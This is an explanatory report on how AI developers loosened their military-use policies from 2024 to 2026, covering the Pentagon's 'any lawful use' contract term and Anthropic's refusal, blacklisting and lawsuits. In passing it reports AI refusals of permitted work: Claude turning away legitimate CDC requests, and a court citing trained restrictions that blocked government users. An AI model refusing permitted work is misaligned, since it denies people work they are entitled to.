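Shoker watched OpenAI revise its policy several times. She recalls that the company banned all military use when she joined in 2021, and she describes the wording that replaced the ban in 2024 as "light on specifics, to put it mildly". Her main example is from February 2026, when Bloomberg reported that a Pentagon drone-swarm trial was using OpenAI's open models. A spokesperson answered that any such use would have to comply with the usage policy. Shoker points out that this settles very little, because if the model turns spoken orders into digital ones, whether it helps to build a weapon depends on whether one considers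 the model alone or the whole system.

She advises readers to be wary when a company says its technology has no "offensive" or "kinetic" use, since an autonomous weapon depends on much more than its trigger. Her view that the vagueness is intentional is an inference, but it fits OpenAI's conduct in January 2024, when Felix declined to tell The Intercept whether the new ban on harm covered all military use.

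### Google drops its pledges

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the entire passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) established the change from screenshots of the earlier page. Google's spokesperson referred reporters to a blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, whose technology Google had reportedly promised to keep out of military hands.

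In that post, Google's *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and Manyika described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security". They did not mention that the pledges had been removed, and Senator Markey's office raised this omission in a letter to the company.

Google kept weaker versions of two of its four old exclusions. It still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. It dropped the weapons and surveillance pledges without replacing them. Before February 2025, a Google employee could have objected to a targeting system because the company had ruled out such work. Afterwards, the employee would have had to argue that the system's risks were too great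 for its benefits.

The post also contained the closest thing to an argument from rivals' behaviour. Google would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on "general purpose, widely-available technology", and Hassabis and Manyika noted that many organisations and governments were now developing AI for national security. This is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, in which a company judges the harm it adds against what others already supply. Google had listed nearly the same considerations in 2018, including whether a technology was "unique or more generally available", but they applied then alongside a fixed list of exclusions that no longer existed in 2025.

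### Were the companies following one another?

No company publicly cited another American developer's change as a reason for its own. Meta cited Chinese competition, Google referred to a global contest, and OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to useful government work. This is only slight evidence that the companies weren't responding to each other's changes, since companies can easily slant the reasons they give.

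OpenAI moved first, so it cannot have been responding to an earlier loosening in this sequence. It may have envied companies that had never given up defence work, but its own statement and The Washington Times both suggest that it made the change for a customer. OpenAI had opened up most military work by deleting three words. Five months later, Anthropic kept its general rules and added a narrow exception for intelligence analysis, so if it was trying to match OpenAI, it matched only a small part of the change.

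Meta's and Anthropic's announcements in November came too close together for the second to be a reaction to the first. Palantir had already made Claude available through its platform earlier that month, and Anthropic's exceptions dated from June. The AI companies also worked with some of the same contractors. Within about three months, Palantir worked with Microsoft on services using GPT-4, with Meta on Llama and with Anthropic on Claude. Anduril partnered with Meta in November and with OpenAI in December. These contractors were collecting models from several developers to serve the same buyer, which is good evidence of a common cause.

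Such contractors could also have created competitive pressure, since a contractor that can use Llama or GPT-4 has less need to wait for Claude. An executive quoted by Hays described a "massive land grab" for defence business. But competition for a customer does not by itself show that one company's rule change caused another's.

Government demand fits the timing best. On 24 October 2024 the Biden White House issued the first national security memorandum on AI, in which it urged agencies to adopt the technology. OpenAI (2024) published its own approach to national security the same day. OpenAI's examples, quoted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *OpenAI partnerships with US government*, included cyber defence with DARPA and bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Meta and Anthropic made their announcements within two weeks. The memorandum cannot have started work that was already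 under way, but government agencies had been testing these companies' models for months before it was issued.

The 2024 election explains less of the change, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all loosened their restrictions before Donald Trump won on 5 November, though Meta announced its change only the day before. The election may have affected Google, which dropped its pledges two weeks after the inauguration. An AFP report in Fortune (2025) noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended the ceremony.

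The cost of building models affected every company throughout the period, so it helps explain why defence money was attractive but not why any company acted in a particular month. The defence money then available was also small compared with that cost. Hays put the industry's costs at hundreds of billions of dollars and the Defense Department's official AI contracts at close to $1 billion over two years. Investors valued the prospect of long contracts more than immediate income. Money is an even weaker explanation for Meta, which gives Llama away. Hays also reported that layoffs had discouraged employee protest, which would have made it easier for all the companies to loosen their restrictions at the same time.

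Of these companies, Google is the most likely to have been responding to competition or imitating its rivals. It moved last, after three rivals had accepted defence work and been criticised for it. As in the debt-collection example, a company may expect a smaller public backlash once others have gone first. Google's post also contains the words "we believe democracies should", which had appeared in OpenAI's October statement, as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach*. By then, though, such phrases were common in Washington, and the White House memorandum had made a similar case for staying ahead of foreign adversaries.

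However, Google loosened its written policy further than its rivals had. OpenAI and Anthropic still had rules against weapons work when Google deleted its own, and Google had always allowed the kinds of non-weapons work that OpenAI had only recently accepted. Google can't have been catching up with their written policies, though it may have been catching up with what they were doing, especially after the Anduril deal. It might well have kept its pledges longer if the other three had kept their restrictions. But a new administration and a more eager customer could have led to the same deletion, and there isn't enough public evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

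### The July 2025 contracts

The Defense Department soon began paying the developers directly. In June 2025 it awarded OpenAI a one-year contract worth up to $200 million, which Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* called the company's first formal Pentagon contract. The department wanted prototypes for both "warfighting" and office work, with possible uses ranging from military healthcare to cyber defence. In *OpenAI Awarded $200M US Defense Contract, Announces OpenAI for Government*, McKay reported bids from twelve companies and expected the award to put pressure on Anthropic and other rivals.

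In July, the department announced awards with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic said in its announcement that Claude was already used in operations on classified networks through Palantir, and that it had built versions of the model specifically for national security agencies. The department now had four developers under contract on similar terms and could use the competition among them as leverage.

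## How did "any lawful use" become the standard term in Pentagon AI contracts?

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The order is in an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the name the Trump administration has used for the Defense Department since September 2025. Hegseth also wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". By the 8 July deadline, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for lawful use on classified networks, and Anthropic had refused.

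The department had already made this demand of Anthropic before the January order extended it to every supplier. In autumn 2025, the two were discussing how to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits over the dispute.

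### What the term changes

A usage policy lets the supplier forbid legal uses of its model. Under "any lawful use", the law is the only limit, and the military is the first to interpret it. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. A supplier's policy can forbid them from using a model to combine those records into profiles of individuals, but a contract for any lawful use allows it as long as the law does. If the law later becomes more permissive, so does the contract, without the supplier's consent.

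Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that AI would now have to meet only the legal standard that governs force in general. But Hegseth did not cancel the department's existing policy on human control of weapons, and Defense One expected commanders to interpret the combination in different ways. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* warned contractors that the "any lawful use" clause would conflict with ordinary acceptable-use policies, and that willingness to support unrestricted lawful use might help decide who won contracts. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, describes such explicit wording as unusual in defence contracts and points out that Anthropic's original agreement did not contain it.

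### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had already given up many of its restrictions. In June 2024, it ruled out malicious cyber operations even for agencies it granted exceptions. By January 2026, according to the district court, its policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. In the negotiations, it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

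Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits on different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because he considered current models too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve them. Anthropic could therefore drop the weapons limit if its models improved, but better models would only make surveillance more effective.

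Amodei put these arguments to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in emails that began in December. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) concluded from the emails that the two men were fighting over who decides how the military uses AI, not over access to Claude. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk or use a law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

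Amodei refused on 26 February. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

### Who accepted, and when

| Date in 2026 | Company | Permitted use | Limits the company has claimed | Who controls the safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February (reported) | xAI | "All lawful use" | None known | Not disclosed |
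| 27 February, amended by 2 March | OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, high-stakes automated decisions | OpenAI, by its own account |
| 27 April | Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google, which reportedly must adjust them at the government's request |
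| 1 May | The three above, with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | Not disclosed for the five additions | Not disclosed for the five additions |

Until xAI signed, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that the department was also speeding up talks with Google and OpenAI as it prepared to drop Anthropic, and that officials insisted both companies would have to accept the same standard. One source told Axios that OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal". OpenAI signed four days later, hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported Anthropic's stand (Fortune, 2026).

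Google took two months longer, amending its existing contract on 27 April, the same day that more than 560 of its employees published a letter urging Pichai to refuse such work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The reported terms were looser than OpenAI's. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* described language against mass domestic surveillance and unsupervised autonomous weapons, but a source said Google had no veto over what the government did. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quoted Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who dismissed the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

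Google still turned down some military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that agrees to any lawful use can refuse to build a particular weapon, but it gives up its say in how the military uses the general model it has already supplied.

The Department of War's 1 May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, brought the list to eight companies. xAI was listed as SpaceX, which had absorbed it, and Meta was absent. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked whether all eight had accepted identical terms and whether the department had made any of them an offer it withheld from Anthropic. She also asked why the list included Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public.

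### What OpenAI's agreement limits

OpenAI has published more of its contract than any of the other companies, and it claims the agreement has "more guardrails" than Anthropic's earlier one. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract starts by allowing "all lawful purposes", and its limits on weapons and automated decisions prohibit little that the law doesn't already prohibit.

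The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, the clause forbids nothing. According to Warren, no law bans the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the department decides what is appropriate. The clause on automated decisions is similarly limited to decisions for which existing rules already require a person's approval.

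OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the weapons directive by its 2023 date, but in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The clause on human control refers to law and policy in general, with no date.

The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law, and TechRadar reported that this left room for mass surveillance. After wide criticism, OpenAI and the department added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and specified that this rules out tracking people with commercially bought data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would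 need a separate agreement.

This addition appears to go beyond existing law, because buying the data is legal but using it to track Americans would now breach the contract. It gave OpenAI much of what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance, though nothing new on weapons. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberately" could exempt information about Americans that the military picks up while watching someone else. The new clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as permitting whatever those laws permit. The Intercept (2026) objected in March that OpenAI had released only "snippets" of the contract, so outsiders could not check how the parts fit together.

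OpenAI relies more on technical controls than on contract wording. It runs the models in its own cloud setup behind filters that it can update, keeps "full discretion" over those filters, and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the agreement does not cover. OpenAI also criticizes other companies for relying on usage policies. The district court's findings support this criticism in Anthropic's case, since Anthropic could neither enforce its two limits technically nor see how the military used Claude. However, a drone with a data link could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre. To stop this, the filters would have to detect what the instructions were for, and OpenAI would have to be willing to block them.

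Despite its safeguards, the agreement loosens OpenAI's restrictions. The company's public policy bans weapons development, but the published contract does not exclude it, and such work is usually lawful for the American military.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

If OpenAI's filters and training are the real limit, how often its military models refuse requests matters as much as the contract's red lines. In September 2026 The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract records from a freedom of information lawsuit, covering the July 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and later amendments. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI's was the only contract for classified networks that the government had handed over so far.

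One document, labelled P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that a separate paper signed by both sides indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 on 6 February. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied that the company had rejected the phrase, that the document was an early draft, and that the signed contract did not contain it.

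The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer wrote that it was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower than OpenAI's because an earlier contract could still have contained the phrase. The passage under the same heading in the 27 February agreement is entirely blacked out.

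The records therefore establish that the department wanted the phrase, but not that OpenAI accepted it. It is also unclear what the phrase would have meant. Khlaaf, the engineer who criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change, thinks it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It may instead have meant fewer mistaken refusals, which a military customer could also want. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The published part of P00003 does not distinguish mistaken refusals from deliberate ones, and that distinction is crucial to a safeguard that depends on the model or its filters refusing requests.

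### Who should decide what the military may do

Part of the Pentagon's argument is that the elected government should decide which lawful operations to carry out, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Michael told Fortune (2026) that a company cannot sell AI to the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in a post quoted by WFMD that control of operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

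The other part is practical. Writing for the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a company supplying a critical system creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. In September, two of three appeals judges found this kind of worry reasonable. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quoted their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

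Amodei conceded much of the democratic argument. He wrote that the department "makes military decisions" and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he accepted that the department could choose another supplier. Anthropic and the department disagreed over whether a company may attach conditions to products it sells to the military. Khlaaf, who wants tighter safeguards than the Pentagon does, is also uneasy about such conditions because they give private companies a role in decisions about war that are "ultimately state obligations".

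The practical argument against Anthropic is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military was running it, and a contract term cannot stop a model halfway through a mission. A refusal learned in training could, but that danger exists with any company's models. OpenAI, by its own account, kept more day-to-day control than Anthropic had, because it runs filters that it can change at will. If that is right, the department accepted a supplier's continuing control over the system while rejecting written limits on two uses. It seems to have objected mainly to the principle that a supplier could prohibit a lawful use.

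The democratic argument also depends on elected officials setting the limits. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing any for military AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a "five-second rule", which would give a human operator at least five seconds to consider a weapon's choice. Voters can hardly hold officials to account for contract terms that senators have not seen, and in July Warren complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing about its contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

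### One buyer or several rivals?

The shared phrase came from the Pentagon. The department demanded the term from Anthropic months before xAI signed, Hegseth then extended the demand to every supplier, and officials told OpenAI and Google that they would have to meet it. The companies would probably have ended up with similar wording even if they had not been watching one another. The four older contracts, from July 2025, all contain an information-sharing provision, which also suggests that the department worked from a template.

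The department also used the companies against one another. At their meeting on 24 February, the day after news of xAI's deal, Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. This was partly a bluff, since only xAI had a new agreement for classified use and officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult. By May the claim was much closer to the truth. The New York Times, as quoted by Warren, reported that officials hoped the new deals would "push Anthropic to drop its reservations".

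For OpenAI, Anthropic's refusal probably mattered more than xAI's acceptance. Anthropic was about to lose its place on the classified networks, and the department turned to OpenAI with what Axios's source called "a new sense of urgency". In the debt-collection example, each company that loosens its restrictions makes it easier for the next to do the same, whereas here Anthropic's refusal made it more profitable for a rival to agree. OpenAI says that it wanted to calm the conflict and that it asked the department to offer every company the same terms. Both motives may have played a part. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have refused if xAI had too, though the document OpenAI signed on 6 February suggests that it was expanding its military work before either rival's decision.

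A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner, in *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), that the company was part of a "broad consortium" of AI laboratories serving national security. This is the best sign that Google was imitating other laboratories. But The New York Times had reported that Google was close to a deal before OpenAI signed, so OpenAI's acceptance can at most have made an existing plan easier to defend. If reports that Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI are correct, it did not copy OpenAI's terms either.

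Other companies' acceptance of the term did not make Anthropic give in, but it reduced what Anthropic's refusal could achieve. In early February, Anthropic's model was the only one on the military's classified networks. Michael told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the military had moved about 90% of that work to other suppliers by September. He called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Anthropic was still contesting its exclusion in October, when it sought a new hearing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

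## What does it cost a company not to match its rivals?

A company that keeps a restriction its rivals have dropped can lose the contract at stake, and then other customers who want to avoid the dispute. The customer it turned down may punish it. It also gives up whatever influence it had over how that customer uses the technology. However, it may gain consumers, recruits and public sympathy. Anthropic's refusal of the "any lawful use" term in February 2026 is the best-documented case, partly because the company had to estimate its losses in court.

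### The designation and whom it bound

On 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that depended on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within days the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun to stop using Claude.

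A supply chain risk designation lets the government shut a supplier out of sensitive computer systems without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Hegseth used two laws. The first, which Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military networks, defines the risk as one that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The second, from 2018, refers more broadly to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the government had never before used the label against an American company in this way.

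In early March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. In September, around the deadline, Michael said about 90% of classified work had moved.

The order also covered contractors, but its reach was disputed. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude to analyse maintenance records for the air force and to answer questions from airline customers. The formal designation required the company to stop the first use. Hegseth's post seemed to forbid the second as well. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that the older law gave him no power to do that. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei told customers in March that the designation covered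 Claude only "as a direct part of" contracts with the department. But many companies acted before the dispute was settled. Trade associations told the district court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

### Anthropic's losses and its growth

The contract itself was a small part of Anthropic's business. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg estimate that it was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of the company's annual revenue. The 1% figure overstates the contract's share because $200 million was the most it could pay over two years.

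The larger risk was to Anthropic's other business. When the company sued on 9 March, three of its executives gave the estimates below, which Reuters listed in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (The Standard).

| Business at risk | Anthropic's estimate | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | Anthropic expected to lose it immediately |
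| All public sector customers | More than $500 million a year | Forecast, if defence contractors cut ties |
| Work for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in future sales | A partner had switched to a rival's model |
| Deals with financial institutions | About $180 million | Negotiations disrupted |
| Two other contracts | $20 million | One paused, the other cut by half |
| The whole company in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars" | Forecast |

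The specific commercial losses in the table come to about $300 million, more than half of it in stalled deals that might still go through. Anthropic reached billions by estimating how many customers would read Hegseth's order in the broadest way and leave. More than 100 business customers had asked about the consequences of dealing with the company, so the fear was real. But Anthropic was also trying to persuade a judge that it needed urgent help, which gave it a reason to emphasise the worst outcome. Billions in losses were only a possibility in the March declarations, but Defense News reported in September that, according to Anthropic, the designation had cost it billions.

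Meanwhile, Anthropic grew very fast. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives its reported first-quarter revenue as $4.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $33 billion over nine months. According to GovConWire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*, a funding round completed after the dispute began valued the company at $965 billion.

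Growth on this scale shows that Anthropic could afford to refuse, but the company might have grown faster without the dispute. The government argued in court that the higher valuation showed the company had not been harmed, and the judge replied that her injunction had been protecting it since March. Because of the injunction, nobody knows what the full set of orders would have cost.

Limited computing power may be another reason why losing customers did Anthropic little damage. By the early summer, demand for Claude had strained the company's supply, according to Particle News. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its product can give a departing customer's capacity to someone else. Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to customers' disappointment with some of its models and the strength of OpenAI's.

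The gains are even harder to measure than the losses. The day after the ban, Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, which suggests that the publicity brought in consumers. But the chart measures downloads over a short period, and most of the year's new revenue may not have come from those users. Employees of OpenAI and Google, who are potential recruits, filed court briefs in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. This is a sign of goodwill at its two main rivals, but it doesn't show that anyone changed jobs.

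Investors disagreed about the effect on Anthropic's reputation. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* reported that some backers feared the company would look hostile and anti-American, while others supported it. In its October filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic also warned that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protection. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a further warning of "disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's views on safety. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so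 these warnings are weak evidence of actual losses.

### Two courts, two designations

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The company brought the rest of its case before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation under the older law. She left the department free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

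In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. In its order, quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. So from then on, Anthropic could sell to most of the government but not to the department that had started the dispute.

On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition of a supply chain risk. She based much of her reasoning on the government's own conduct. Its whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation,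 Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government had first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but later dropped this claim and argued that the company might tamper with a future version.

On 25 September 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the military to use Claude in a continuing operation overseas. Katsas concluded that the department could not be sure the model would work as intended. He found that Anthropic had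 received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. He also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured regulation.

The majority deferred heavily to the government, saying that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had reviewed much of the same history and found less in it to support the government. In her account, Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the overseas use, and nobody showed that the company had tried to stop it.

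According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. The majority's position looks weakest there, because the definition starts with sabotage and malicious tampering, and a restriction that a supplier announces openly and writes into a contract resembles neither. The majority needs the broader words "otherwise manipulate" to cover it. On that reading, many suppliers whose products refuse some requests could count as supply chain risks. CCIA, a technology trade association, called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned that it left contractors less certain of their position.

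On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quoted Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Until the court acts, the military and its contractors can't use Claude in the department's systems, but other agencies can still use it, and so can contractors for unrelated work.

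The two rulings also differ on why Anthropic was punished. If Lin is right, a company that refused the same term quietly might have lost only the contract. But if refusing was enough to bring the punishment, as the majority held, any supplier that insists on similar limits runs the same risk.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's experience with Project Maven, a drone-footage contract, was much milder. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel the contract, and around a dozen resigned. In 2018 Google decided not to renew it, but kept working until the term ended in 2019.

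Google's Project Maven contract was worth about $15 million, though internal emails reported by The Intercept showed that its sales team had hoped for as much as $250 million a year. Palantir took over much of the work. In 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project.

Google gave up more in October 2018, when it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, and that it lacked some of the necessary security approvals. Without those approvals Google might not have won anyway, so it is hard to count the whole contract as a cost of restraint. The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI, and in 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle each won a share of its replacement, worth up to $9 billion in total.

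Trump was also president when Google withdrew, but while officials criticised the company, the government did not try to keep other customers away from it. Google also made things easier for the department by letting a small contract expire, while Anthropic wanted to keep supplying a model the military already depended on, under conditions the department no longer accepted. Amodei had offered to help move the work to another company, but that did not prevent the designation.

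### Does refusing only change the supplier?

People who favour accepting such work often argue that someone else will do it anyway, perhaps with less care. Maven supports their argument, because the project grew after Google left and Palantir had fewer qualms about it. In 2026, eight companies accepted lawful-use terms within about two months of Anthropic's refusal.

A company that leaves also loses influence over how its customer uses AI. Anthropic's influence was already limited because it could not monitor compliance with its two restrictions or enforce them technically. But the contract did forbid the restricted uses, and Claude's training affected how it responded to requests. Anthropic loses both forms of influence as the department moves its work to other models.

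Still, the refusal had effects beyond a change of contractor. The department needed more than six months to move its classified work, so no other company could replace Anthropic immediately. The dispute also drew attention to the contract OpenAI signed the same day, and the resulting criticism led OpenAI to add a stronger clause on domestic surveillance. There is no sign that the dispute had a similar effect on contract terms for autonomous weapons.

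The refusal partly worked against Anthropic's aims. Because of it, the department learned not to rely on one supplier, which puts the next company that wants to refuse in a weaker position. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, said that Anthropic's early work on classified networks had "paved the way" for the others. If so, Anthropic made itself easier to replace in 2026 by agreeing to that work in 2024.

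The argument also runs into the collective action problem. Each of several equally capable developers can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing, but if they all reason this way, the customer never has to negotiate. The argument doesn't address objections to taking part either, since an engineer who refuses to build a targeting system may already know that someone else will build it.

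### Is punishment by the government competitive pressure?

One way to tell whether a loss came from competitive pressure is to ask whether Anthropic would have suffered the same loss if every rival had refused too. The lost contract counts as competitive pressure by this test. If no other supplier had been willing to accept the term, the department would have had to keep Anthropic's limits, do without the technology or try to force a company to provide it. The loss of influence also depended on rivals, because it happened when the department could turn to them instead.

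The designation is different because the government imposed it, and no rival asked for it or had to do anything for it to take effect. The government used powers that a private customer doesn't have, and the designation affected buyers who had no dispute with Anthropic. A bank that paused a deal in March might later buy a rival's model, but it hesitated because of the government's order. If Anthropic had given in to avoid the designation, it would mostly have been responding to coercion by a customer it shared with its rivals.

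Rivals still affected how credible the threat of exclusion was. Before the deadline, Hegseth had threatened either to exclude Anthropic or to compel it to supply Claude. Compulsion makes sense if the department needs the company, while exclusion is a sensible threat only if the department can manage without it. xAI's agreement made exclusion a somewhat more realistic option, and OpenAI's made it more realistic still.

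Even then, parts of the government still wanted to use Anthropic's models. In April the company announced Mythos, a powerful new model offered for cyber defence. According to news reports cited by the district court, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, began deploying it that month. A developer with a less valuable model would not have had this protection.

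## Have pre-release testing periods shrunk across the industry?

OpenAI gave some testers far less time with its models in 2025 than in 2023. The few available figures all concern OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the rest of the industry did the same. No customer asked for shorter tests in the way the Pentagon asked for "any lawful use", so competition is a more obvious explanation here than in the military cases. But companies also have reasons to test faster that are unrelated to competition. In 2026 the US government began pushing for more testing by asking developers for access to their most powerful models before release.

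### What testers do with the time

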